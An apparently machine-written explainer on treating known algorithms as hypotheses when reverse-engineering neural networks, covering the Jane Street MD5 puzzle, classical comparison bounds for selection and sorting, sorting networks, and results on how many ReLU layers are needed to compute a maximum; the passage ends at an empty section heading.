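# Using Known Optimal Algorithms as Hypotheses When Reverse-Engineering Trained Neural Networks

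## What does it mean to treat a known algorithm as a hypothesis about a network?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Usually an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, and the people who ran the procedure can read every weight and still not know how the network does it. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts it with behavioural study, which treats a network as a black box and records only which outputs go with which inputs.

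Analysts often begin by guessing that a network uses a known algorithm (a step-by-step procedure) for its task. They work out which values should appear inside the network if the guess is right, then look for them. Selecting and sorting numbers are good tasks for studying this practice because theorists have proved how few comparisons they require.

### The Jane Street puzzle

In February 2025 the trading firm Jane Street published a network with all its weights and invited people to work out what it did. The network took a short piece of text as input and output 0 for almost any text. On the puzzle page, Jane Street suggested starting with the last two layers. A layer is a group of neurons that compute at the same stage. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant called its bias and, in this network, applies ReLU, or max(0, x), which turns negative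 numbers into zero. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), a write-up of the puzzle, counts 2,721 layers of weights.

The firm afterwards described how one solver, a university student named Alex, reached the answer. He saw immediately that every weight was a whole number. Training does not produce weights like that, so somebody must have designed the network. The last two layers then turned out to have a simple job. For each of sixteen bytes they took an incoming value v and a stored value x and computed

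ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1).

For whole numbers, this equals 1 when v = x and 0 otherwise. For example, if v exceeds x by 5, the terms are 4, −10 and 6, which sum to 0. The last layer adds up the sixteen results and subtracts 15, so the total is positive only if all sixteen bytes match. The network therefore ended in an equality test against a stored 16-byte number, and the remaining task was to learn what the earlier layers did to the text before the test.

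Alex first tried to solve the puzzle without guessing the algorithm. He converted the network into a system of constraints for a solver program and merged redundant neurons, which reduced roughly 2 million nodes to 75,000. He then switched to a different kind of solver, but after a day it still had 20,000 variables it could not eliminate. He made more progress by considering what the puzzle's designer was likely to have used. A puzzle that people can solve but a search program cannot probably contains a function that is hard to run backwards, and the standard examples are hash functions, which scramble a text into a number of fixed length. The layer widths repeated one pattern 32 times, which fit a hash function, though according to ChatGPT it fit nearly all the common ones. So Alex typed strings into the network, computed several common hashes of the same strings with ordinary software,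 and compared them with the values in the second-to-last layer. Only MD5, an old and widely used hash function, matched.

Matching MD5 on some strings did not prove that the network always computed it, and the network in fact gave wrong hashes for inputs longer than 32 characters. To find the fault, Alex recorded the successive values of each variable in an ordinary MD5 program and searched the network for neurons that held the same values. He could then follow a long input through the network to the point where its values differed from the algorithm's. The first seven layers stored the length of the text incorrectly. They stored a length of 384 bits as the bytes 384, 0, 0, 0, where MD5 requires 128, 1, 0, 0. Jane Street had not known about the bug, and finding it did not help Alex solve the puzzle. He solved it by hashing pairs of English words until one pair, "bitter lesson", gave the stored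 number.

Jane Street had built this network by hand to compute MD5, so it contained a known algorithm to find. A trained network may not contain one, and trained networks seem to be harder to read. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave the language model GPT-6 Astra 1,461 problems that involved building, modifying or analysing small networks. It solved all 478 in which the researchers had written the weights with a program, and 241 of its 243 failures involved trained weights. However, most of those 241 problems also depended on how a network behaves on real data that the model never received. When problems with trained networks didn't depend on such data, it failed only about 6% of them. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 29 of 30 problems from the tasks that had been hardest for GPT-6 Astra.

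### Training, recurrent networks and transformers

Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts with random weights and adjusts them over many thousands of steps to lower the loss. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. Each step calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. An ordinary loss depends only on the outputs, so training doesn't directly favor one way of getting the right answers over another.

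ReLU neurons are well suited to comparing numbers because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). A single neuron with weights 1 and −1 computes ReLU(a − b), and adding b gives the larger number.

A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and keeps a fixed number of values, the hidden state, which it updates after each item. The ones in ARC's *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny models that the Alignment Research Center released in January 2026, are about as simple as such networks get. The hidden state h starts at zero, and each new number x changes it by the rule

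h(next) = ReLU(W·h + w·x),

where the matrix W and the vector w hold trained weights. After the last number, another matrix converts h into one score for each position in the list. ARC trained one family of these models to give the highest score to the position of the second-largest number.

A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes all positions of its input together. Each position has a vector, a list of numbers, and the network's components read from these vectors and add their results back into them. Some components are ordinary layers of neurons, which work on each position separately. The others, called attention heads, move information between positions. For a given position, a head scores every position it may draw on, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses them to add a weighted average of information from those positions to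 the given position's vector.

A head thus does two jobs, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed can be studied separately. The score that position i gives to position j comes from multiplying their two vectors through a single matrix, built from the head's "query" and "key" weights. This matrix, called the QK circuit, determines which positions the head attends to. A separate matrix, called the OV circuit, is built from the "value" and "output" weights and determines what the head copies from those positions. A head can attend to the right position and copy the wrong information, or the reverse, and the two faults show up in different matrices. "Circuit" can also mean, more broadly, any part of a network whose components together produce some behaviour.

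### The function and the algorithm

Suppose a network outputs the second-largest number in every list of four numbers. Given 7, 3, 9, 5, for example, it outputs 7. We then know which function it computes (which output goes with each input), but we don't yet know its algorithm (the steps it takes to get from input to output).

One procedure goes through the list from left to right and keeps the two largest numbers so far. After two items it holds 7 and 3. The 9 replaces the 3, the 5 changes nothing, and the procedure returns 7, the smaller of the two numbers it holds. Another procedure runs a knockout tournament: 7 beats 3, 9 beats 5, and 9 beats 7 in the final. The second-largest number can have lost only to the winner, so it is either 5 or 7, and one more comparison picks 7. The two procedures give the same answer on every list, but they compute different intermediate values and can make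 different numbers of comparisons. The scan always works out the second largest of the first three numbers, which the tournament doesn't need, while the tournament always works out the larger of the last two. These values may happen to match on a single list, but they differ across many lists, so someone who can read the network's internal values (or, better, alter them and watch the output) can tell the procedures apart.

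Correct outputs are weak evidence of which algorithm a network uses. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) describes agreement on all inputs as the weakest form of equivalence, because infinitely many algorithms agree with any given one over a finite set of inputs. For example, quicksort and mergesort both sort lists, but quicksort splits a list around a chosen element and mergesort combines lists that are already sorted. Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* treats them as two algorithms for one function.

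An exact rule for when two procedures count as the same algorithm would help, but one may not exist. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no precise definition captures what people mean by the phrase. Euclid found the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction. Modern textbooks use division, which takes fewer steps, and most mathematicians call both versions Euclid's algorithm. A common variant of quicksort picks its splitting element as the median of three items from the list. Going from three items to five, or from five to seven, hardly seems to make a new algorithm, but if the sample grows to the whole list, finding its median is nearly as hard as the sorting itself. The paper concludes that sameness depends on what one wants the algorithm for.

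Anyone who claims to have found an algorithm in a network therefore has to say what would count as a match. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a satisfactory explanation has a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", a map between the network's internal values and the algorithm's variables. Alex's map from neurons to MD5's variables was a "where". A match also depends on the level of detail. Researchers have disagreed about whether networks trained on the same arithmetic task learn the same algorithm, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion to comparisons at different levels of description. Two networks with different circuits can still follow the same scheme when described more abstractly.

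### Textbook and unfamiliar algorithms

A textbook algorithm is one that somebody had described for the task before anyone looked inside the network. Examples are MD5 for Jane Street's puzzle, and the scan and the tournament for finding the second-largest number. An unfamiliar algorithm is one that an analyst finds in a network and nobody had described for that task before.

A network can learn an algorithm that is new to researchers but that they can still understand. For *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. Some networks represented numbers as points on a circle and added their angles, a method researchers had already described, which the paper calls the Clock. Others took the midpoint between the two points and worked out which slice of the circle it fell in. The paper calls this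 method the Pizza and describes it as "previously undescribed, less intuitive, but comprehensible".

The Pizza algorithm was unfamiliar in 2023, but an analyst who studies a similar network today can test for it from the start. Which algorithms count as known also depends on what the analyst has read. Alex had to ask ChatGPT which hash functions were in common use before he could try them.

### The case for starting from known algorithms, and the case against

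An analyst needs a hypothesis even when every weight is open to inspection, because a trace of the network's arithmetic is as long as the computation itself and therefore close to useless. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls such a trace the "straightforward explanation" and points out that it is always available and even amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output. A known algorithm is short, and anyone can calculate the values of its named variables in advance for any input. Several known algorithms therefore give the analyst several definite predictions to test, most of which must be wrong. Alex spent hours looking for legible sub-circuits without knowing what they should compute, and found none that explained the network. Once he had MD5 to compare against, he matched the neurons and traced the bug in two days.

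Comparing a network with a known algorithm can be useful even when the two don't match exactly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument from cognitive science, where researchers have long compared human judgement with ideal solutions and learned from the differences. In one of its examples, a correct counting procedure would be equally accurate whether the answer is 29 or 30, which gives researchers a reason to test a model on both. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in written text.

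The opposite worry is that analysts will find only what they look for. A list of known algorithms leaves out any procedure that nobody has described. If the network uses such a procedure, a familiar algorithm may fit well enough that analysts stop searching. Several studies had suggested that networks reliably rediscover known algorithms, but in "The Clock and the Pizza", Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's design or starting weights could lead to a different algorithm, or to several running in parallel. Barez and colleagues similarly point out that methods that describe a network using predefined concepts cannot discover a concept nobody specified, which is a serious limitation when the aim is to catch unforeseen failures.

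An incorrect MD5 hash is easy to recognize, so a near match could not have fooled Alex. An analyst of a trained network lacks this protection, because the values inside the network usually match a candidate algorithm only approximately, and the analyst has to judge how close the match must be.

GPT-6 Astra's failures suggest that a plausible first idea can easily go unexamined. In the cases that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani analysed in detail, the model had committed to an assumption and either did not test it or ran a test that could not have exposed the mistake. In one task, it had to rewrite the last layer of a network that sorted pet photographs into 20 breeds, so that each pair of look-alike breeds became one class. On all ten networks, it averaged the two breeds' weights or used a blend close to the average, never tested the result, and failed. Taking the larger of each pair of weights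 works on eight of the ten. When the researchers added to the instructions that the numbers entering the last layer are never negative, the model found that rule itself and passed on eight networks.

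## What does the classical theory of selection and sorting prove?

The scan and the tournament for finding the second-largest number both compare two numbers at a time. Theorists usually measure the efficiency of such procedures with the comparison model, which counts comparisons but not the work of storing earlier results or choosing what to compare next. A procedure may check which of two numbers is larger, but it may not add the numbers, read their digits or use them in any other way. The model assumes that no two numbers in the list are equal, and the measure is normally the number of comparisons made on the worst input.

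A procedure of this kind is a tree of comparisons. The first comparison is at the root, and each of a comparison's two outcomes leads either to another comparison or to a leaf that holds an answer. The number of comparisons in the worst case is the tree's depth, which is the length of its longest path. *Selecting the 7th Smallest of 16 Elements Takes Exactly 28 Comparisons* (Cremer, 2026) explains that one tree of depth k is enough to show that k comparisons suffice, but a proof that k comparisons are necessary has to cover every possible tree.

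### The largest number and the full order

You can find the largest of n numbers with n − 1 comparisons by going through the list and keeping the larger number each time. No procedure can do it with fewer. Every number except the largest must lose at least one comparison, because if two numbers had never lost, either could still be the largest. Each comparison has only one loser, so n − 1 losers require at least n − 1 comparisons.

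The standard lower bound for sorting comes from counting possible orders. A list of n different numbers can arrive in n! orders, and a sorting procedure must treat each order differently, so its tree needs at least n! leaves. A tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves. Sorting therefore takes at least ⌈log₂ n!⌉ comparisons in the worst case (the brackets mean rounding up). Four numbers have 24 orders, and 2⁴ is only 16, so four comparisons are too few. Five are enough, because two pairs can be sorted with one comparison each and then merged with at most three more. Ten numbers have 3,628,800 orders, so the bound is 22. For long lists, the bound grows roughly as n log₂ n.

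Counting possible outcomes gives a weak lower bound for selection. The largest of ten numbers could be any of the ten, which gives a lower bound of four comparisons, but the actual minimum is nine. Cremer makes the same point with four numbers, where the bound is two and the minimum is three.

### The second-largest number

An obvious way to find the second-largest number is to find the largest, remove it, and find the largest of what remains. This takes (n − 1) + (n − 2) = 2n − 3 comparisons, or 17 for ten numbers. The online textbook OpenDSA includes a faulty proof that no algorithm can use fewer, and explains that the proof wrongly assumes every algorithm must do something that one algorithm does. In particular, an algorithm does not have to compare the largest number with all the others.

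A knockout tournament avoids most of those meetings, because only the champion can have beaten the second-largest number. Goldwasser (2014), in *Sample Proof*, counts the cost from the fact that everyone except the winner loses exactly once, which makes n − 1 matches. The champion plays at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ of them in a balanced bracket, and the runner-up must be among the opponents it beat. Finding the largest of those takes at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ − 1 further comparisons, and the total is

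n + ⌈log₂ n⌉ − 2.

With ten numbers, five matches leave five winners. Two more matches and a bye leave three, another match and a bye leave two, and the final brings the total to nine matches. The champion has beaten at most four opponents, and three comparisons find the largest of them. The tournament needs at most 12 comparisons, five fewer than the obvious method.

Schreier described this method in 1932, and Kislitsyn proved in 1964 that no procedure needs fewer comparisons in the worst case. A common proof uses an imagined adversary who decides the result of each comparison without having fixed the numbers in advance. The adversary may choose each result to force as many further comparisons as possible, provided that some ordering of the numbers fits all the results so far.

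Let k be the number of comparisons that involve the champion. Besides the champion and the runner-up, there are n − 2 numbers, and each must have lost to a number other than the champion. If one of them, x, had not, we could move x up to just below the champion without contradicting any answer, and x would then be second. These n − 2 losses are separate comparisons that don't involve the champion, so the procedure makes at least n − 2 + k comparisons in total.

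It remains to show that the adversary can make k large. Lecture slides from Temple University do this with weights:

- Every number starts with weight 1.
- When two numbers meet, the adversary lets the heavier one win, and it takes over the loser's weight. The loser's weight drops to 0.
- If both weights are already 0, the adversary gives any answer that fits the earlier ones, and no weight moves.

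A number has weight 0 exactly when it has lost. At the end only the champion is unbeaten, so it has the whole weight n. It only ever beat numbers no heavier than itself, so no comparison more than doubled its weight. Growing from 1 to n therefore took at least log₂ n comparisons, so k is at least ⌈log₂ n⌉. Adding n − 2 gives a lower bound equal to the number of comparisons the tournament uses.

### The running top two, and the average case

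The scan compares each new number with the smaller of the two it holds and discards the new number if it is smaller still. Otherwise, it compares the new number with the larger of the two to determine their order. If the list is in increasing order, every new number requires two comparisons, so the scan makes 1 + 2(n − 2) = 2n − 3 comparisons, the same as the obvious method. For ten numbers, that is 17 comparisons, compared with 12 for the tournament.

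Increasing lists are rare, however. Suppose that all orders are equally likely. The i-th number costs one comparison for certain, and a second one only if it is among the two largest of the first i, which has probability 2/i. The average cost is therefore

1 + Σ (1 + 2/i), summed from i = 3 to n,

where the leading 1 is the comparison between the first two numbers. The sum of 1/i from 1 to n is the harmonic number Hₙ. Leaving out the terms for i = 1 and i = 2 takes away 3/2, so the average is 1 + (n − 2) + 2(Hₙ − 3/2), which simplifies to

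n − 4 + 2Hₙ.

For n = 10, Hₙ is about 2.93 and the scan averages about 11.9 comparisons. It needs the maximum of 17 for about one input order in 7,000. The tournament is still slightly ahead on average, but the gap is almost gone. It averages 11.4 comparisons, because in a balanced bracket of ten the winner plays four matches from four of the starting places and three from the other six.

The scan is also close to the best a one-pass method can do. Ružička's *Bounds for On-Line Selection* proves that finding the k-th largest number on-line takes at least ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉·n comparisons, minus a constant. For k = 2, this bound is 2n minus a constant, and the scan takes 2n − 3. The tournament needs fewer comparisons because it can return to numbers it has already compared.

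On long lists, a mixture of the scan and the tournament needs fewer comparisons on average than the tournament alone. David Matula suggested it in the 1970s, and the University of Waterloo course notes *Matula's 2nd Largest Algorithm* describe it. The method runs a knockout on a random sample of n/log₂ n numbers, then scans the rest of the list, starting with the sample's champion and its last opponent as the two numbers held. Since those two are already large, few later numbers beat either of them. If the sample's champion is the largest number in the whole list, the procedure goes back to the opponents it beat in the knockout. The average number of comparisons is n + 2 ln ln n plus a constant, against roughly n + log₂ n for the tournament. For a million numbers, 2 ln ln n is about 5 and log₂ n is about 20. In the worst case, the total rises to near 2n, because an unlucky order can make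 almost every number outside the sample require two comparisons.

The best method for the worst input need not be the best one on average. Training usually draws examples at random and rewards good results across them, so a worst-case proof would be the wrong basis for predicting what a trained network does, even if the network's computation were measured in comparisons.

### The median

Nobody knows the minimum number of comparisons needed to find the median in the worst case. Sorting the list and reading off the middle takes about n log₂ n comparisons. *Time Bounds for Selection* (Blum, Floyd and colleagues, 1973) gave a procedure that finds the item of any rank in at most 5.4305n. *Exact Lower Bounds for the Number of Comparisons in Selection* (Dörrer, Gendle and colleagues) reports that the best method now takes about 2.95n comparisons in the worst case, and that the best lower bound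 is about 2n. Paterson conjectured that the true figure is about 2.41n. On random input, one method averages about 1.5n comparisons, according to the University of Waterloo notes. That is below the proven lower bound for the worst case, so the average-case and worst-case minimums differ here too.

For short lists, computers can search for the exact minimum number of comparisons. Dörrer and colleagues found it for every rank in lists of up to 15 numbers; the median of 15, for example, takes 27 comparisons. They also corrected an earlier computer result for the fifth-smallest of 15, which takes 24 comparisons rather than 25.

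Cremer's own result is that finding the seventh-smallest of 16 items takes exactly 28 comparisons. The program that achieves this has 329 functions. It first compares eight pairs, then pairs the winners for four finals, then runs a small tournament among the losers of those finals. These steps use 15 comparisons, and Cremer found no short set of rules for the remaining comparisons, of which there are up to 13. The procedure is optimal, and a machine-checked proof confirms that it works, but an analyst could hardly use it as a hypothesis about a network because it has few named steps to look for.

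### Sorting networks

In a tournament, earlier results determine what to compare next, but hardware designers often want a fixed plan that runs the same way on every input. A comparator takes two numbers and puts the smaller on one wire and the larger on the other. A sorting network is a fixed arrangement of comparators that sorts every input. Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues (2022) stress in *Monotonic Differentiable Sorting Networks* that sorting networks are not neural networks, despite the name. A sorting network's size is its number of comparators, and its depth is the largest number of comparators on any path from input to output. Comparators on separate wires can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the network takes.

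Testing a sorting network on all n! orders of its inputs quickly becomes impractical as n grows. By the zero-one principle, a network of comparators that sorts every list of 0s and 1s sorts every list. For ten inputs, this reduces the number of tests from 3,628,800 to 1,024. To see why the principle holds, suppose that a network outputs some number a ahead of a smaller number b. Replace every input that is at least a with 1 and every smaller input with 0. The replacement never reverses the order of two numbers, so each comparator still sends the matching values down the same wires. The output now has a 1 ahead of a 0, so the network fails on a list of 0s and 1s. This proof relies on the units being comparators, so it doesn't apply to an arbitrary device that sorts.

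Batcher's bitonic network, from 1968, sorts by merging. To sort 7, 3, 9, 5, it first puts the first pair in increasing order and the second in decreasing order, which gives 3, 7, 9, 5. The list now rises and then falls. The next layer compares each number in the first half with the one two places later, 3 with 9 and 7 with 5, and puts the smaller in the first half. That gives 3, 5, 9, 7. Everything in the first half is now smaller than everything in the second, so one more layer sorts each half and gives 3, 5, 7, 9.

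Longer lists work in the same way, with the comparisons starting half a list apart and the distance halving at each layer. Merging a list of length m takes log₂ m layers. The network builds sorted lists of length 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the total depth is 1 + 2 + … + log₂ n, or

log₂ n · (log₂ n + 1) / 2.

For 16 numbers that is 10 layers, and for 1,024 it is 55.

The formula gives a good depth, but not always the minimum. Wang (2025), in *Depth-13 Sorting Networks for 28 Channels*, lists the best known depths for up to 32 inputs. Sorting 16 inputs takes 9 layers and sorting 10 takes exactly 7, but beyond 17 inputs the exact minimums are mostly unknown. Wang reduced the best known depth for 28 inputs from 14 layers to 13 by joining parts of smaller networks and using a solver to fill in the rest. Record networks tend to be irregular. Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues (2021) note in *Differentiable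 Sorting Networks for Scalable Sorting and Ranking Supervision* that those found by evolutionary search lack a simple, regular structure.

The depth of a sorting network cannot grow more slowly than log n. Sorting needs about n log₂ n comparisons, and a layer has room for at most n/2 comparators, so the network needs at least roughly 2 log₂ n layers. In 1983 Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi constructed a network, known as AKS, whose depth grows in proportion to log n, the best possible order of growth, but its constant factors make it useless in practice. Jimbo and Maruoka (1991), in *Selection Networks with 8n log2 n Size and O(log n) Depth*, reported that the constant for its size was still above 1,000 despite efforts to improve the construction. Petersen and colleagues cite optimistic estimates that AKS would be faster than Batcher's network only for lists far longer than 10⁸⁰ numbers.

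### Why a fixed network cannot take the shortcut

A knockout bracket built from comparators outputs the largest number on a known wire. Finding the second-largest is harder. In a bracket of eight, the two losing semi-finalists also come out on known wires, but only one of them lost to the largest number, and which one depends on the input. An adaptive procedure can use the earlier results to ignore the other semi-finalist. A comparator network can't, because its comparators join the same wires on every input.

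The network can instead carry the top two numbers through the bracket. To merge two pairs, it compares their larger numbers, compares their smaller numbers, and then compares the loser of the first comparison with the winner of the second. For ten numbers, five comparators form the pairs, and four merges use three comparators each. The total is 17, the same as the scan's worst case, but the network uses all 17 on every input.

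*Fragile Complexity of Comparison-Based Algorithms* (2019) shows that a network that selects the t-th smallest of n numbers, for t up to n/2, needs at least on the order of (n − t)·log(t + 1) comparators. Alekseev had proved the bound for networks that separate the t smallest numbers from the rest. The paper extends it by showing that a selection network also separates the numbers this way, since the same output wires carry the numbers below the selected one on every input.

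The bound gives only an order of growth. For t = 2, which by symmetry covers the second-largest as well as the second-smallest, the number of comparators grows in proportion to n, so the bound does not prove that 17 comparators are the minimum for ten numbers. The bound is much stronger for the median. A network needs on the order of n log n comparators to find it, which is within a constant factor of the number needed to sort the whole list, while an adaptive procedure needs fewer than 3n comparisons.

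### Rank counting

Another fixed plan compares every pair of numbers at once, then counts how many others are larger than each number. The largest number has a count of 0, the second-largest a count of 1, and so on. With 7, 3, 9 and 5, the counts are 1, 3, 0 and 2, so the second-largest is 7.

Rank counting is very inefficient in its number of comparisons. It makes n(n − 1)/2 of them, or 45 for ten numbers, while the lower bound for sorting the list completely is 22. But all of its comparisons can be made at the same time. The tournament for ten numbers needs four rounds to find the largest and up to two more to find the second-largest, while rank counting needs one round of comparisons followed by some addition. Rank counting also gives every rank at once, so the same procedure can find the median instead of the second-largest by selecting a different count.

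Rank counting is not a valid comparator network, because it uses each number in nine comparisons at once and a wire can enter only one comparator at a time. The comparison model allows it and counts only the comparisons, not the work of tallying their results. Rank counting might well suit a machine with many parallel units and efficient addition, though layers of ReLU neurons have their own resource requirements even for computing a single maximum.

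### What "optimal" covers

A proof of optimality applies to a particular measure of work. The scan and the knockout both find the largest of n numbers in n − 1 comparisons, which is optimal. *Fragile Complexity of Comparison-Based Algorithms* also measures the largest number of comparisons that any single item takes part in. The scan does very poorly by this measure, because if the largest number comes first, the scan compares it with all n − 1 others. In a balanced knockout, no number takes part in more than ⌈log₂ n⌉ comparisons, and the adversary's weights show that no procedure can guarantee a lower maximum.

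Some changes to the rules make little difference. *On Selecting the Second Largest with Median Tests* considers procedures that can also test whether a given number is the median of three. Median tests reduce the worst-case number of tests needed to find the second-largest number by at most one.

Other limits were never proved. The discrete Fourier transform turns n samples of a signal into the strengths of n frequencies. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, computes it in about n log n operations. For decades nobody improved on this by more than a constant factor, and many people believed the logarithm was necessary. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that does slightly better, though in *Faster Fourier Transform*, Cook (2026) called the gain very theoretical.

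A much larger improvement followed on November 24. As Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, OpenAI proved that the minimum number of operations is about n times the square root of log n, with matching upper and lower bounds apart from arbitrarily small powers of the logarithm. The machine-checked proof counts gates in linear circuits, where each gate multiplies two available values by any constants and adds the results. It does not count moving data or preparing the constants. At a million samples, taking the square root reduces the logarithm from roughly 20 to 4.5. The best possible saving is therefore four- or fivefold, before accounting for the work the model ignores, and MRI scanners and audio software will keep using the FFT.

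In 1973, Jacques Morgenstern published a proof that n log n operations are necessary for circuits in which no constant is larger than 1 in absolute value. The new circuits use larger constants, so his bound doesn't apply to them.

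## Do those optimality results apply to neural networks?

They don't, because the proofs rule out operations that neural networks use. Morgenstern's bound doesn't cover the new Fourier circuits for much the same reason. The comparison model forbids arithmetic, but a neuron adds and scales its inputs, and ReLU(a − b) gives the amount by which a exceeds b. The proof for the second-largest number relies on an imagined adversary who can answer "larger" or "smaller" without fixing the numbers, and who would lose most of that freedom if the answers had to reveal differences.

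Comparison counts also don't measure the resources a network needs. A network does the same arithmetic on every input, so it can't save work by skipping comparisons that earlier results make unnecessary. It also carries out all the operations in a layer at the same time. The resources that matter are depth (the number of successive layers), width (the number of neurons per layer) and precision (the number of digits the weights need). For selection, most theorems about these resources concern finding the largest of n numbers.

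### The tournament as a network

A single hidden layer, meaning one layer of ReLU neurons between the input and the output, can compute max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). The layer also has to pass b through unchanged, but ReLU would turn a negative b into zero, so the network represents b as ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). This takes three neurons in total.

A knockout tournament repeats this step. For the inputs 7, 3, 9 and 5, the first hidden layer yields 3 + ReLU(7 − 3) = 7 and 5 + ReLU(9 − 5) = 9, and the second yields 9 + ReLU(7 − 9) = 9. The additions between the two layers need no extra neurons, because the second layer's weights can include them. Each hidden layer halves the number of candidates, so the maximum of n numbers takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers. Ten numbers take four hidden layers with 31 neurons in total.

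Hertrich, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks*, conjectured that no network can compute the maximum with fewer hidden layers. The first case, that one hidden layer is too few for three numbers, was already settled. A ReLU neuron with two inputs bends along the whole straight line where its weighted sum is zero. A network with one hidden layer outputs a weighted sum of such neurons, so it also bends only along whole lines. But max(0, x₁, x₂) bends along three half-lines that meet at a point. Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, repaired a gap in the original proof, which did not account for the fact that neurons bending along the same line can cancel each other.

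The conjecture also mattered for functions other than the maximum. Every function that a ReLU network computes is piecewise linear, meaning it consists of finitely many flat pieces joined without jumps. Wang and Sun showed in 2005 that any such function of n inputs can be written by adding and subtracting maxima of n + 1 linear expressions. A network can compute these maxima in parallel, so any depth that is enough for the maximum of n + 1 numbers is enough for every piecewise linear function of n inputs.

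### The collapse of the conjecture

The conjecture implied that five numbers need three hidden layers. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, found a formula that needs only two:

max = ½(P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + Q − R₁₃ − R₁₄ − R₂₃ − R₂₄).

Here P₁ is the largest of 2x₅, x₁ + x₂ and max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄), and the other P terms have the same form with the roles of the first four numbers exchanged. Q is the largest of 2x₅, x₁ + x₂ and x₃ + x₄. Each R term is the largest of those three values and one more sum, which is x₁ + x₃ for R₁₃. The first hidden layer computes maxima of pairs, and the second combines them.

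For the numbers 7, 3, 9, 5 and 4, the P terms are 16, 14, 18 and 14, and Q is 14. The R terms are 16, 14, 14 and 14. The total is 76 − 58 = 18, and half of that is 9. The formula works because P₃ equals 2x₃ when x₃ is the largest, and the other eight terms cancel in pairs. If x₅ is the largest, all nine terms equal 2x₅, so adding five and subtracting four leaves 2x₅. No procedure in the comparison model could use this formula, because the formula requires comparing sums such as x₁ + x₂ with 2x₅.

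Bakaev and colleagues nested the formula inside itself to compute the maximum of n numbers (for n ≥ 4) in ⌈log₃(n − 2)⌉ + 1 hidden layers, with a number of neurons that grows linearly with n. They did not know whether two hidden layers were enough for six numbers.

Rueß, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, settled every case up to twelve numbers by computer. They allowed only maxima of pairs in the first hidden layer, and each unit in the second took the larger of two sums of those maxima. The order of the inputs doesn't affect their maximum, so the researchers averaged each candidate unit over all orders and then had to check only sorted lists, where the maximum of a pair is the later number. This turned the search into a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve exactly. For twelve numbers, the solution used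 16,536 of more than 12 million candidates. They didn't have the computing resources to solve the case of thirteen. Based on these results, they made the opposite conjecture, that two hidden layers are always enough.

Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues proved this in *Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need* in October 2026, and two other groups proved it at about the same time. For one of the paper's two proofs, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 found patterns in small cases, proposed the central constructions, and later wrote a machine-checked version.

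The table gives the longest list whose maximum each construction can compute.

| Hidden layers | Tournament | Bakaev and colleagues | Rueß and colleagues | Brunck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 | any length |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 | any length |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 | any length |

### How the two-layer proof works

The proof translates functions into shapes. For the maximum of several linear expressions, plot the coefficients of each expression as a point and take the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. For max(x₁, x₂), the points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the shape is the line segment between them. The maximum of three numbers gives a triangle, four give a tetrahedron, and longer lists give the higher-dimensional versions, called simplices. Adding two functions corresponds to adding every point of one shape to every point of the other. Taking the maximum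 of two functions corresponds to taking the smallest convex shape that contains both of their shapes.

A network with one hidden layer can make segments and sums of segments, such as parallelograms and slanted boxes, and can give any of them a negative weight. A second hidden layer can take the convex hull of two such shapes. The simplest useful result is a pyramid, formed from a slanted box and one extra point. The problem is then to build a simplex out of pyramids.

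The pyramids don't have to fit exactly. If you cut a shape in two, the functions of the two parts add up to the function of the whole plus the function of the cut face. The cut face has one dimension fewer than the whole, so its function can be written with maxima of fewer numbers. If two hidden layers are already known to be enough for maxima of that size, the network can compute the cut-face functions in parallel with the rest, which makes it wider but no deeper.

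One proof by Brunck and colleagues starts by enlarging the simplex by a factor of n and cutting it along planes through its centre. With three numbers, the enlarged triangle splits into three copies of the original triangle and three parallelograms. In general, there are n copies of the original simplex, and every other piece is a sum of lower-dimensional simplices, which the network can treat as corrections.

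The proof then covers the enlarged simplex with overlapping pyramids, some with weight 1 and others with weight −1. The overlaps cancel so that, apart from an overall sign, the pyramids cover each copy of the original simplex exactly (n − 1)! times. There are n copies, which makes n! simplices in total, so dividing by n! leaves one simplex, which represents the maximum of n numbers.

### Restrictions that bring the depth requirement back

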